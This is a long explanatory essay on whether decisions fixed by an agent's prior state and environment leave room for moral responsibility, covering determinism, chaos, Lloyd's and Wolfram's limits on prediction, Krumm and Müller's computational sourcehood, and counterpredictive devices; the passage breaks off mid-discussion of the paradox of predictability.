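# Predicting an agent's decisions from its prior state, and what that would mean for responsibility

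## The argument that a decision is fixed by earlier state and environment

Since the Stoics, philosophers have disputed whether people can be responsible for actions that earlier causes determine. Suppose that a person's memories, desires and habits, together with what is happening around them, determine what they decide, and that still earlier conditions determined all of these. Then the decision was determined before the person gave it any thought, and someone who knew enough might have predicted it. Many people conclude that nobody deserves blame or praise for such a decision.

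Baron d'Holbach gave a classic statement of the argument in *The System of Nature* (1770). He wrote that a man has no say in being born or in how his body is made, that other people instil his habits, and that his will plays no part in whether he turns out good or bad.

The argument rests on *determinism*, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* quotes its most famous expression, by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and could calculate the whole future and past from them. Determinism differs from fatalism, which holds that certain events will happen whatever anyone does; under determinism, what people do is among the causes of what happens.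 Determinism also differs from predictability, because a world could have only one possible future even if no one in it could work out what that future was.

### States, environments and a grievance counter

The *state* of an agent is everything about it at a moment that affects what it will do next, including its memories, desires and dispositions. Its *environment* is everything outside it that acts on it. A *model of an agent* is a rule that gives the agent's next action and state from its current state and the environment's effect on it.

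Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, write such a rule as a Moore machine, a construction from the theory of computation. It has a set *X* of possible states and two functions. The readout function *r* gives the action *r*(*x*) for state *x*. The update function *u* gives the next state *u*(*x*, *s*) from the present state *x* and the sensory input *s*. These functions only describe how a system changes and how it affects its surroundings, so the word "machine" does not imply that the system is mechanical.

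A simple example is an agent whose only internal state is a grievance counter that runs from 0 to 3. An insult raises the counter by one and a kindness lowers it by one, but the counter always stays within that range. The agent strikes at 3 and does nothing at lower values. If the counter starts at 0 and the agent receives an insult, an insult, a kindness, an insult and an insult, the counter goes to 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3, and the agent strikes. If only the last input is changed to a kindness, the counter ends at 1 and the agent does nothing. So it takes both the starting state and the inputs to fix whether the agent strikes.

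Different histories can also lead to the same state. Two insults bring the counter from 0 to 2, and so do an insult, a kindness and two more insults. From then on, the agent will act the same way whichever history it had, and one more insult brings a blow. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, build a general method on this fact. They group all the pasts of a process that lead to the same probabilities for its future, and call each group a causal state. Knowing the causal state is as useful for prediction as knowing the entire past, so someone who can read the counter's number doesn't need its history to predict it.

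So far the insults have simply arrived. Virgo and colleagues describe the environment as a second machine, with a state *y* of its own and a function *e* that takes *y* and the agent's action and gives the environment's next state *y*′ and the agent's next input *s*. Joined together, the two machines follow one rule:

*h*(*x*, *y*) = (*u*(*x*, *s*), *y*′), where (*y*′, *s*) = *e*(*y*, *r*(*x*)).

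Nothing enters this joint system from outside. Suppose the insults come from a neighbour who works through a script of five lines: insult, insult, kindness, insult, insult. Each state of the system is a pair, with the agent's counter first and the neighbour's next line second. The system starts at (0, 1) and moves to (1, 2), (2, 3), (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, end of script), where the agent strikes. The starting pair fixed that the first blow would come after the fifth line. Neither number alone would have fixed this. If the counter had started at 1 with the neighbour at line 1, the first blow would have come after the second line, and if the counter had started at 0 with the neighbour at line 2, the script would have ended without a blow.

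### Two kinds of responsibility

A falling branch that breaks a car window causes the damage, but nobody holds the branch morally responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* uses this example to distinguish causal from moral responsibility. The argument concerns only moral responsibility, which can be divided further according to what blame and praise are for.

A person has *desert-based responsibility* for an act if she deserves praise, blame or punishment for the act itself, regardless of any good that response would do. The philosopher Derk Pereboom calls this desert "basic", meaning that an agent who understood that an act was wrong would deserve blame just because she did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) adopts his definition. Some writers test for this kind of desert by imagining an all-knowing judge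 who rewards and punishes people after death, when the treatment can no longer deter, reform or protect anyone. If one person should still be treated worse than another, the reason can only be desert.

*Forward-looking responsibility* means holding an agent to account for the sake of later effects such as reform, protection or repair. The philosopher Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking where reward and punishment will work as motives. This is compatible with fixed decisions, because a rebuke is another input that can change what a person does next, even if that person's state and environment fix every response. Critics object that Schlick left out what blame is about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* reports, R. Jay Wallace replied to a similar account that blame looks back at the person who did wrong, whereas the pursuit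 of good effects extends to anyone the response might influence. In exceptional cases, it could even favour treating a person known to be innocent as guilty.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent's state and environment at the time of a decision fix the decision.
2. Earlier states of the agent and its environment fixed that state and environment.
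3. The chain runs back in this way to the agent's conception, in which the agent had no hand.
4. If things for which a person is not responsible wholly fix an outcome, the person is not responsible for that outcome.
5. So no one is responsible for their decisions.

In the conclusion, on the last line, "responsible" is meant in the desert-based sense. Premises 1 to 3 are claims about how agents and the world work. Premise 4 is the only premise about responsibility, and no observation of agents could establish it. It says that an agent who is not responsible for the start of the chain is not responsible for the decision it leads to.

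The Internet Encyclopedia describes a similar argument, called the Origination Argument. It holds that an agent acts with free will only if she is the ultimate source of her actions. If determinism is true, events outside her control ultimately cause everything she does, so no one has free will. The encyclopedia treats the requirement of being the ultimate source as the only premise open to dispute. Premise 4 has much the same role in the five-step version.

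*Incompatibilism* is the view that free will or responsibility cannot exist if determinism is true, and *compatibilism* is the view that they can. Both are claims about what is possible, so a compatibilist need not think that determinism is true, or even that anyone is in fact free. Compatibilists usually dispute premise 4. They can argue that nobody would blame the grievance counter because it cannot weigh a reason, notice that an insult was a joke, or reconsider its own anger. On their view, a person whose state includes such capacities may be responsible, however that state arose.

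Incompatibilists disagree about whether determinism is true. Hard determinists accept premises 1 to 3 and the conclusion. Libertarians, in the non-political sense, hold that people sometimes act freely and that determinism is therefore false of those acts.

*Responsibility scepticism* is the view that no one has desert-based responsibility, whether or not determinism is true. Hard determinism has few defenders left, largely because of quantum mechanics, and most sceptics now hold what Pereboom calls hard incompatibilism. This position rules out desert whether causes beyond our control determine our acts or chance plays a part in them. These sceptics therefore do not need to prove premises 1 to 3. They usually still accept forward-looking responsibility, and Pereboom would call wrongdoers to account to protect others, restore relationships and improve character.

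### Why conception alone fixes nothing

Whether the counter at 0 strikes depends on what reaches it. Likewise, a person's decisions depend on what happens after fertilisation as well as on the fertilised egg. Identical twins come from one zygote but make different decisions. Premise 3 is therefore not a claim about genes, though it is easy to misread as one. D'Holbach allowed for this, writing that causes act on a man continually from birth until death.

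An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on determinism shows how much a predictor would need to know besides the state of the zygote. Mary looks up at night, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. A month earlier, the light she saw had not yet entered the solar system, so a complete description of the solar system at that time would have left her decision open. If nothing travels faster than light, the description has to cover a sphere one light-month in radius. By the same reasoning, predicting a decision Mary makes at thirty from the time of her conception requires the state of everything within nearly thirty-one light-years of the zygote. The philosopher Jenann Ismael adds that the description must also include the statement that it leaves out nothing that could interfere.

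An agent has no influence on its environment at conception, but it soon gains some. People choose their friends and move house, and a man who hits his neighbours changes how they treat him. Some of what reaches an agent is therefore the result of its own actions. Defenders of premise 3 have to say that these choices, too, came from earlier states and inputs, and so on back to a time before the agent had done anything. The chain has to start with the joint state of the zygote and its surroundings, like the pair (0, 1) in the example of the neighbour. Whether a person can become responsible somewhere along such a chain is a question about premise 4.

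### What physics leaves open

The counter satisfies premises 1 and 2 because its rule was written to satisfy them. Whether the actual world satisfies them is unsettled. In *Determinism and Indeterminism*, the philosopher Robert Bishop gives a test for deterministic laws that he calls unique evolution, which requires that the same state always be preceded and followed by the same history.

Classical mechanics, the theory that inspired Laplace, is not always deterministic. John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there for ever or to start sliding at any moment in any direction, though some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system. Zhihong Xia proved in 1992 that gravity alone can send point-like bodies to infinity in a finite time, even in a system of only five. Since the laws work equally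 well in reverse, they also allow a body to arrive from infinity without any sign of it in the earlier state of the world. Special relativity is more favourable to determinism because it forbids anything to travel faster than light. General relativity raises a new problem, naked singularities, which are places where the equations break down and from which anything might emerge.

Quantum mechanics has not refuted determinism, despite its reputation. Its basic law, the Schrödinger equation, is deterministic. Chance enters if measurement interrupts that law and makes one of several possible results actual, as on the Copenhagen interpretation. On the many-worlds interpretation, nothing interrupts the law, so the theory remains deterministic. David Bohm's version, in which a wave guides particles that always have definite positions, is also deterministic and gives the same predictions as the standard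 theory, although nobody has yet extended it satisfactorily to all of particle physics. Physicists have not agreed on an interpretation. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reported a survey by the journal *Nature* with more than 1,100 respondents. According to ScienceAlert, 36% favoured Copenhagen. The Debrief gives 15% for many-worlds and 7% for Bohm's theory.

The argument about responsibility can hold despite much of this uncertainty, because it needs only the causes of decisions to be deterministic. The philosopher Ted Honderich holds that ordinary causes govern choices and the brain's electrochemical activity, whatever happens among particles. That could be wrong, since chaotic systems can magnify tiny differences and might magnify quantum ones, but Bishop notes that the magnification may be severely limited in physical cases. According to Bishop, the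 behavioural sciences have no theory exact enough for the test of unique evolution to apply. The question therefore can't be settled by psychology, and premise 1, as applied to human beings, is an extrapolation from physics and physiology.

The fundamental physical theories that are deterministic are generally deterministic in both directions, so the present state of the world fixes the past just as the past fixes the present. This counts against the usual picture of a chain that runs only from past to present. Carl Hoefer, Ismael and Barry Loewer have each used considerations of this kind to argue that no one part of history, including the agent's conception, has a special power to determine the rest, and that determinism therefore leaves room for free action. Their opponents can answer that nobody can now control the past, even if the laws are deterministic in both directions.

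### Chance in place of necessity

If decisions involve chance, premise 1 is false, but that alone may not secure responsibility. The model of an agent can easily include chance. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) uses a stochastic Moore machine, in which the present state and the input fix only the probabilities of the next state. Suppose that an insult raises the grievance counter nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it unchanged. An agent at 2 who hears one more insult will then probably strike, but may not, so its past no longer fixes what it does. Yet the agent has gained no new power, because chance affects only which state follows the insult, and that state then determines what the agent does.

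*The replay argument against agential control* (Pruss, 2022) describes how Peter van Inwagen illustrated the difficulty. Someone chooses between A and B, and the universe then replays many times from just before the choice. Van Inwagen thinks the proportions of A and B will settle down, much as the proportions of heads and tails do over many coin tosses. A thousand replays of the last insult would give about nine hundred blows, and nothing about the agent beforehand would distinguish the replays with a blow from those without. If everything about the agent up to the moment of choice is compatible with either outcome, the agent does not seem to settle which one occurs. Sceptics call this the problem of the disappearing agent.

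The libertarian Robert Kane answers by placing the chance in the choice itself, at moments when a person is torn between two courses and has reasons for each. Whichever course the person chooses, they will have acted for their own reasons, so the choice differs from a coin toss. Other libertarians, including Timothy O'Connor, hold that the agent causes the decision directly, and that earlier events do not cause the agent to do so. That would supply the missing control, but many philosophers doubt that the idea is coherent, and hard incompatibilists add that it does not fit our best physical theories. Kane's proposal is easier to reconcile with physics, but it leaves van Inwagen's question unanswered, since the same torn person with the same reasons would choose A in some replays and B in others.

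## The difference between a fixed decision and a predictable one

Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate all of history from the state of the world at one instant. This picture combines determinism with the claim that somebody could know the future in advance. Keil (2008), in *Determinism*, observes that Laplace merged the two, and advises separating them because the claim about knowledge brings problems of its own. The confusion lasted until at least 1982, when Karl Popper defined determinism in terms of predictability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

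Whether a decision is fixed does not depend on who is observing it, but whether it is predictable depends on what the predictor knows, how precisely they know it, how fast they can calculate and how often they are allowed to be wrong. An *external predictor*, such as Laplace's intelligence, is outside the world it predicts and does not affect it. An *embedded predictor* is part of the agent's world and can affect it. Keil points out that an embedded predictor cannot collect the data Laplace's intelligence has, because every measurement uses energy and so changes the state it is trying to record. A decision is *predictable in principle* if some predictor, given enough information and computing power, could work it out before the agent makes it.

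### Four combinations

A thermostat's decisions are both fixed and easy to predict. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, describes it as a device with two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", and two outputs, furnace on and furnace off. Anyone who knows the setting and the room temperature knows what it will do. The version of the grievance counter without chance is almost as easy to predict.

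A decision can also be predictable without being fixed. With the nine-in-ten version of the counter, a forecaster cannot be sure whether any one agent will strike. But if a thousand such agents whose counters are at 2 each hear one insult, the number who strike will be between 870 and 930 more than 99 times in 100. Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, call this regularity "a kind of long-run determinism". A single decision can also be nearly certain. If an insult has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing to raise the counter, a forecaster who predicts a blow will almost never be wrong, although the past still leaves both outcomes open.

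Suppose a man will go out tonight only if a certain radioactive atom decays within its half-life. If quantum chance is real, his decision is neither fixed nor predictable, because the complete state of the world this afternoon makes him equally likely to go out or stay in, and the best possible forecaster will be right half the time.

That leaves fixed decisions that nobody can predict. They matter most for the argument about responsibility, and they can arise in several ways.

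### Chaos

A decision can be fixed but unpredictable if it depends on details too fine to measure. Suppose an agent's state is a number between 0 and 1. Every minute the number doubles and drops any whole part (*x* → 2*x* mod 1), so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. The agent answers yes to any request when the number is at least one half and no when it is lower. The starting number therefore fixes every answer the agent will give.

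An agent that starts at 0.3 goes through 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. One that starts at 0.301 goes through 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816, 0.632, 0.264 and 0.528. The two give the same answers for six minutes, but in the seventh minute the first agent answers no and the second answers yes. The gap between them has doubled every minute, from 0.001 to 0.128.

Better measurement helps only a little. If a predictor knows the starting number to one part in 10<sup>15</sup>, that is like knowing the distance from the Earth to the Sun to within 0.15 millimetres. After *n* steps the error is 2<sup>*n*</sup> times as large. Since 2<sup>50</sup> is slightly more than 10<sup>15</sup>, after about 50 steps the error covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and the measurement no longer helps with prediction. An instrument a million times as accurate would add only 20 more steps. This happens because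 doubling a number written in binary moves every digit one place to the left. The answer after 50 steps is the fifty-first binary digit of the starting number, and someone who knows only the first fifty has no information about it.

Systems of this kind are *chaotic*. Keil describes them as systems in which the same causes still have the same effects, but similar causes do not have similar effects. He adds that researchers have described the response of nerve cells to periodic stimulation as chaotic in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that chaos may prevent any reasonable finite agent from predicting even one well-defined part of the world for a limited time. Prediction fails when the predictor has to round the starting number. An external predictor who knew the number exactly would have no trouble, though that might mean knowing infinitely many digits.

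### No method predicts every decision-maker

Even exact data may not be enough to predict a decision, because the predictor still has to calculate the outcome. Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, assumes that people and other decision-makers obey the laws of physics and that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, can simulate those laws. He uses "decider" for anything that settles a yes-or-no question, including a dog that has to fight or flee.

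Every decider, and every question one could ask a decider, can be given a number. Asked question *k*, decider *d* eventually answers yes, eventually answers no, or deliberates forever. A general method of prediction would be a program *f* that correctly predicts which of these happens for any *d* and *k*. Lloyd shows that no such program can exist. He adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

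The proof uses a table with a row for each decider and a column for each question. Here is one corner of such a table, with invented entries.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Decider 3 | no | yes | never answers |

If *f* existed, a programmer could use it to build a contrarian. Given question *k*, the contrarian uses *f* to look up what decider *k* does with question *k*. It answers no if that entry is yes, and yes otherwise. From the diagonal of the table above, it would answer no, yes and yes to the three questions. It therefore disagrees with decider 1 on question 1, with decider 2 on question 2, and so on. But the contrarian is itself a program, so it must have its own row, say row 500. On question 500 it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible, so *f* cannot exist.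 The contrarian calculates the forecast itself, unlike a person who hears from somebody else what they are about to do.

Although the theorem rules out a method that works for everyone, a particular person may still be easy to predict. Lloyd uses himself as an example. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length, felt that anything was possible, and ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew that he would. Lloyd's proof shows that any given method must fail for some decisions, and that nobody can list in advance all the decisions for which it will work. If methods are allowed to make mistakes, better ones can lower the failure rate but cannot bring it to zero.

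This theorem also has little bearing on decisions that people actually reach. The obstacle for *f* is recognising the deciders that will never answer. If an agent reaches a decision, a predictor with an exact copy of her can find that decision by running the copy until it stops.

### Prediction against a deadline

Lloyd addresses this difficulty by giving every decider a deadline of *T* computational steps, where *T* depends on the length of the descriptions of the decider and the question. A decider that has not answered by the deadline is counted as answering no, so a dog that has not decided to flee by then must fight. This makes every decision predictable, because one can run the decider for *T* steps and look at the result. The remaining question is whether a general method can make its prediction within the same number of steps.

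Suppose it can. Then a new contrarian *g*, which answers *g*(*k*) = NOT *f*(*k*, *k*), can also finish within the deadline, since reversing an answer takes almost no work. So *g* is one of the deciders that *f* predicts, and when *g* is given its own number, its answer must be *f*(*g*, *g*). But *g* is defined to answer NOT *f*(*g*, *g*). This contradiction means any general method must overrun the deadline for some decisions. Lloyd takes this technique from Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who showed in 1965 that a number of steps proportional to *T*<sup>2</sup> is enough to compute *g*.

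"Longer" here refers to steps, not seconds. A predictor whose computer runs a thousand times as fast as the agent's brain may well finish first, and Lloyd imagines a machine that simulates your brain and presents you with your decision before you have reached it. The theorem also covers only some decisions. Lloyd goes beyond his proof when he writes that predicting people's decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them. Someone who only wants to predict what one person will have for lunch may find a quick method that works for that person.

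Lloyd extends the argument to deciders that can simulate others and themselves, and finds that such a decider must sometimes fail to answer questions about her own future decisions. If she has a deadline, simulating her own decision takes longer than making it. If Laplace's intelligence is part of the universe it studies, it must also fail to predict its own actions.

Lloyd thinks people feel free because they cannot predict their own decisions, and he bases a test on this idea with four questions. Am I a decider? Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate? Can I model, at least in part, my own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can I predict my own decisions beforehand? Anyone who can truthfully answer yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe they have free will. A thermostat does not qualify, because it is too simple to model itself, but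 Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system might.

His test is about the belief in freedom, which could be false even if it has a good explanation. He leaves the reader to decide whether the theorems justify a central feature of free will, as a compatibilist might hold, or explain an illusion, as an incompatibilist might. He also accepts that a neuroscientist monitoring a woman's brain signals might correctly predict her decision while she is still uncertain.

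### Processes without shortcuts

The contrarian is built to defeat a predictor, but Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many processes nobody designed for that purpose are also hard to predict. His main examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change together, step by step, according to a fixed rule.

Some rules allow a shortcut. If each cell takes the colour of its left neighbour, the pattern moves one cell to the right at each step, and anyone can describe the row after a million steps without working out the rows between. Rule 110 looks almost as simple. A cell becomes black if it or its right neighbour is black, unless the cell and both its neighbours are black, in which case it becomes white. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first six rows from a single black cell are 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001, and later rows soon become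 very intricate.

Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if there is no substantially quicker way to find out what it will do than to go through its steps. Astronomers can calculate where a gas planet will be without following its molecules, so its orbit is reducible. Wolfram strongly suspects that the overall behaviour of a brain is irreducible, even if all its parts follow definite laws. He argues that people call a system free mainly because they cannot readily predict it, and irreducible systems meet that standard without outside randomness.

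Wolfram did not define irreducibility exactly. Krumm and Müller (2023) report in *Free Agency and Determinism* that Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed a definition, under which a function is irreducible if every efficient program that computes its *n*th value must in effect compute all the earlier values too. It is unclear how many functions satisfy this definition, and the claim that human decisions are irreducible remains a conjecture.

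Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, objects that irreducibility depends on the level of description. The motion of the air molecules in a room is extremely complicated, but the air's pressure, volume and temperature follow a simple law, *pV* = *nRT*. Similarly, Lloyd's wife could predict his order without knowing anything about his neurons. Sornette concludes that irreducibility reflects a failure to find the right variables. That is too strong as a general claim, because the gas law can predict the air's pressure but not where a particular molecule will be. Some questions about a person may be like predicting the pressure and others like predicting the molecule's position, and the brain's complexity alone isn't enough to tell which are which.

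The logician Selmer Bringsjord raised a different objection. Krumm and Müller report that he called Wolfram's account "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong". A will that appears free may not be free, and he noted that Wolfram never suggests our decisions are free. The objection applies equally to Lloyd. If freedom only meant being hard to predict, a person could lose it because someone else got a faster computer.

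### The cook and the safe

Marius Krumm and Markus Müller, two physicists in Austria, accept Bringsjord's distinction and look for something in the theory of computation that bears on actual freedom. Philosophers use *sourcehood* to mean being the origin of one's own act in the way responsibility requires. Krumm and Müller propose a computational counterpart to it, which they introduce with a story.

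John knows how to make thousands of breakfasts and chooses among them by how he feels. Some mornings he thinks of his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Other mornings he remembers his travels in Vietnam and makes pho. In this example, physics is deterministic and computable. One evening, scientists scan John and his apartment perfectly, load the data into a powerful computer and lock it in a safe, where nothing John thinks or feels the next morning can affect it. The computer simulates the night and the morning and predicts the Canadian omelette, which is what John makes.

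The scientists might then tell John that his feelings that morning made no difference, since the computer reached the same result from the previous evening's data alone. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives the story two endings. In one, the simulation finishes half an hour before breakfast and witnesses can confirm the forecast. In the other, it finishes late, and the scientists open the safe in front of John after he has eaten. Krumm and Müller argue that any conclusion about John's freedom should be the same in both cases, because the troubling fact is that something reproduced his decision apparently without him, however long the computer took. If they are right, results about speed, including Lloyd's theorem about deadlines, do not address what is troubling about the case.

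They ask instead what had to happen inside the safe. If the computer could find the answer without anything like John's memories of his wife, he would have reason to worry. But suppose every successful simulation has to contain a working copy of those memories and feelings. Then the scientists are wrong to say that John's thoughts made no difference, because the computer needed the same thoughts to predict his breakfast. A process has *computational sourcehood* if reproducing its outputs typically requires going through a nearly exact copy of its steps, however slowly.

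### What Krumm and Müller established

To make this exact, they treat John as a Turing machine *T*, his state and surroundings on the previous evening as its input *x*, and the computer in the safe as a universal machine *U*, which can imitate every other machine. Given a description *p*<sub>*T*</sub> of any machine *T*, *U* produces the same output as *T* would:

*U*(*p*<sub>*T*</sub>, *x*) = *T*(*x*).

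They conjecture informally that for a large class of machines *T*, every universal machine will, on most inputs, pass through exact copies of *T*'s successive states on the way to the output. The claim covered "most" machines in the 2021 version and "a large class" in the published version of 2023.

The conjecture holds for a universal machine from a standard textbook by Frederick Hennie. That machine keeps a list of *T*'s rules and a coded copy of *T*'s memory. It looks up the rule that applies, updates the copy and repeats. An observer who knows the code can therefore read off each state of *T* in turn.

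The conjecture does not hold for every *T*. Krumm and Müller describe a machine that computes an enormous prime number, never uses it and stops without any output. A universal machine could have a special instruction to recognise this machine and stop at once, without ever reproducing the computation. The conjecture therefore has to exclude trivial or grossly inefficient machines, and nobody has yet defined exactly which machines those are.

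It is harder to say what counts as containing a copy. Krumm and Müller show that it is not enough for a simple decoding rule to be able to extract *T*'s states from *U*'s. If a machine only counts its own steps, a decoding rule can read the count, run *T* for that many steps itself, and present the result as if it came from the machine. By that standard, a clock simulates everything, including John. Requiring the decoding rule to be fast does not help, because this trick works even for rules whose running time grows only in proportion to the amount of data they read.

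The same answer also excludes cases it should include. Krumm and Müller sketch a universal machine that simulates *T* faithfully but encrypts every part of *T*'s memory that it is not currently using. The machine contains a copy of *T*, but no simple rule can extract it. Their argument is informal and rests on three explicit assumptions.

Their last proposal requires the decoding rule to preserve structure rather than be simple. Whenever two states of *T* are close together, the states of *U* that represent them must also be close. The counting machine fails this test under the most obvious measure of closeness, but they doubt that this measure is the right one. They leave both the definition and the conjecture to future work.

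Even a proof of the conjecture would not establish that John is responsible for his breakfast. To call him the source of his choice, Krumm and Müller have to identify him with the pattern of thoughts and feelings that his brain carries, so that the computer contains a second instance of John. Many compatibilists would agree to that. An incompatibilist can also agree, and then point out that both instances got their starting state from the previous evening. The conjecture would show that nobody can leave John out of the calculation, whereas the Origination Argument requires him to be the *ultimate* source of his choice. Krumm and Müller write of "free agency" rather than free will, and set questions of praise and blame aside.

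### Fixed all the same

One recent argument draws on these limits further and is an attempt to ground autonomy itself in undecidability, which means that no general procedure settles every case of a question. According to this argument, if it is undecidable whether an agent will ever achieve its long-term goals, then its behaviour is computationally irreducible and outside observers cannot predict it. The agent would therefore have to act for itself to survive or reach those goals.

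A question about the long run can be undecidable even when the next step is obvious. For example, a program that checks whole numbers one by one for some property is entirely predictable at every step, even if nobody can tell whether it will ever find a number with that property. And even if an agent has to act for itself, its state and environment may still determine what it does.

Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth go further and treat uncomputability as the mark of a third kind of cause, besides determinism and chance. In their model, an agent's natural drives can favor one choice and her understanding another. Her will determines how much weight each gets, and no program can compute that weight. A conscientious criminal wavers between the two, while a saint always follows her understanding. The saint is therefore predictable, yet in their view she is as free as anyone can be. They infer that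 the will must come from something outside physics, and they accept that no experiment could demonstrate this.

Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth's proof that no program can predict every agent uses the same kind of contrarian as Lloyd's. That contrarian is an ordinary set of instructions and needs nothing from outside physics, so the fact that no program can solve the general problem is not evidence for a third kind of cause. They also say that free will as they describe it would count as deterministic in a more powerful theory that allows devices able to solve the halting problem. In such a theory the choice is fixed, although no computer can work it out.

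The other limits do not affect causation. In the doubling rule, the starting number fixes every answer, including the fifty-first. Each decider in Lloyd's table may follow its rule without exception, each row of Rule 110 fixes the next, and the state of the cook and his apartment the evening before fixes his omelette. Premises 1 to 3 of the argument about responsibility do not involve a predictor, so rejecting them requires a break in the chain of causes, and none of these results provides one. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a person whose whole life is foreseen by Laplace's intelligence to a marionette. It adds that we are alarmed by the strings, which would be there even if no one could predict how the marionette will move.

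## What happens when an agent learns a prediction about itself

Lloyd's contrarian has to calculate the forecast that it defies, but a much simpler machine can defy a forecast that somebody else supplies. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. A superintelligent computer called SIP9000 has to predict which. The world is deterministic, and SIP9000 knows all the laws of physics and exactly how the box works. It must record its prediction at 11:59 by pressing a red or a blue button. But a small circuit makes the red button light the blue bulb and the blue button light the red one, so SIP9000's prediction will be wrong whichever button it presses.

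A *counterpredictive device* is a machine or person that does the opposite of whatever prediction it receives. If the world is deterministic, its state at 11:58 fixes which bulb will light, and SIP9000 has a complete description of that state, yet it cannot give the right answer. Philosophers call this puzzle the *paradox of predictability*. Counterpredictive devices are easy to build. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) presents one as a fourteen-line computer program that asks the user to predict whether it will choose "true" or "false" and then chooses the other.

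Karl Popper began the modern discussion in 1950. According to Takács, he used Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to argue that no physical system can completely predict itself. He concluded that even a world governed by classical mechanics would be indeterministic. In the 1960s Donald MacKay imagined a brain that works as mechanically as clockwork and a computer that predicts what the brain's owner will do. Learning the prediction would change the owner's brain in a way the prediction hadn't taken into account. In 1965 Michael Scriven added an agent who deliberately defies the prediction. Ismael (2019) explains in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that nobody discloses the prediction in Scriven's version. The agent has the same information as the predictor, repeats the calculation and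 does the opposite. This started an argument about whether the agent or the predictor would calculate faster. Speed doesn't matter for SIP9000, because the box reacts only after SIP9000 has pressed a button.

### Predictions that stay true when announced

Let *p* be a prediction announced to an agent, and let *f*(*p*) be what the agent then does. The prediction is true only if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point* of *f*. If 0 stands for blue and 1 for red, the box follows the rule *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*. The only solution to *p* = 1 − *p* is 1/2, and SIP9000 has no button for that value, so no prediction announced to the box can be true.

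Searching for an answer by trial and error does not help. In an example from Syrakos, a computer must predict whether the last domino in a row will fall, and it must signal "fall" by putting a block where it will hold the domino up. If the computer first assumes that the domino will fall, it calculates that it will place the block and the domino will stand. It then assumes that the domino will stand, calculates that it will fall, and repeats this cycle forever.

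Suppose the predictor can announce any probability *p* that an agent will act, and the agent, on hearing it, acts with probability 1 − *p*. Announcing 0.9 lowers the probability to 0.1, and announcing 0.2 raises it to 0.8. Announcing 1/2 makes the probability 1/2, so that announcement is accurate, but it is also the least informative one possible.

Even when a prediction is given as a probability, it can be impossible to announce a correct one. Suppose an agent is told the probability *p* that she will act, and she acts exactly when *p* is below 0.5. If she hears 0.3, or any other value below 0.5, she is certain to act, so the correct probability was 1. If she hears 0.5 or higher, she is certain not to act, so the correct probability was 0.

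The difficulty comes from the sudden jump at 1/2. If an agent's response changes without jumps as the announcement changes, *f* always has at least one fixed point. Since *f*(0) cannot be less than 0 and *f*(1) cannot be more than 1, the graph of *f* starts on or above the line *f*(*p*) = *p* and ends on or below it, so an unbroken graph must meet the line somewhere. Herbert Simon used this kind of reasoning in 1954 to show that a pollster could publish an accurate election forecast even if voters reacted to it. Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay at home when she looks safe, so that her share of the vote is 72% minus a fifth of the share the pollster announces. She gets 57.6% if the pollster announces 72%, but 60% if the pollster announces 60%.

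An agent can also have more than one fixed point. Someone who always does what she is told she will do follows the rule *f*(*p*) = *p*, so "you will go" and "you will stay" would each come true if announced. Any forecast the predictor announces to her will be correct, but only because she follows it like an instruction.

### Why SIP9000 fails

Philosophers agree that SIP9000 must fail, but they disagree about whether the cause lies in disclosing the prediction, in the calculation, in the data or in the laws of nature.

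In a 2010 paper that revived the debate, Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers attributed the paradox to disclosure of the prediction. As Takács reports, they held that it arises only if the predictor is embedded in the world, the agent learns of the prediction, and the agent is counterpredictive. A prediction of Jacob's vote can be right, however contrary he is, if the letter telling him about it arrives after the election. An external predictor can also calculate that SIP9000 will press the blue button and that the red bulb will then light, since its own prediction has no effect on the box.

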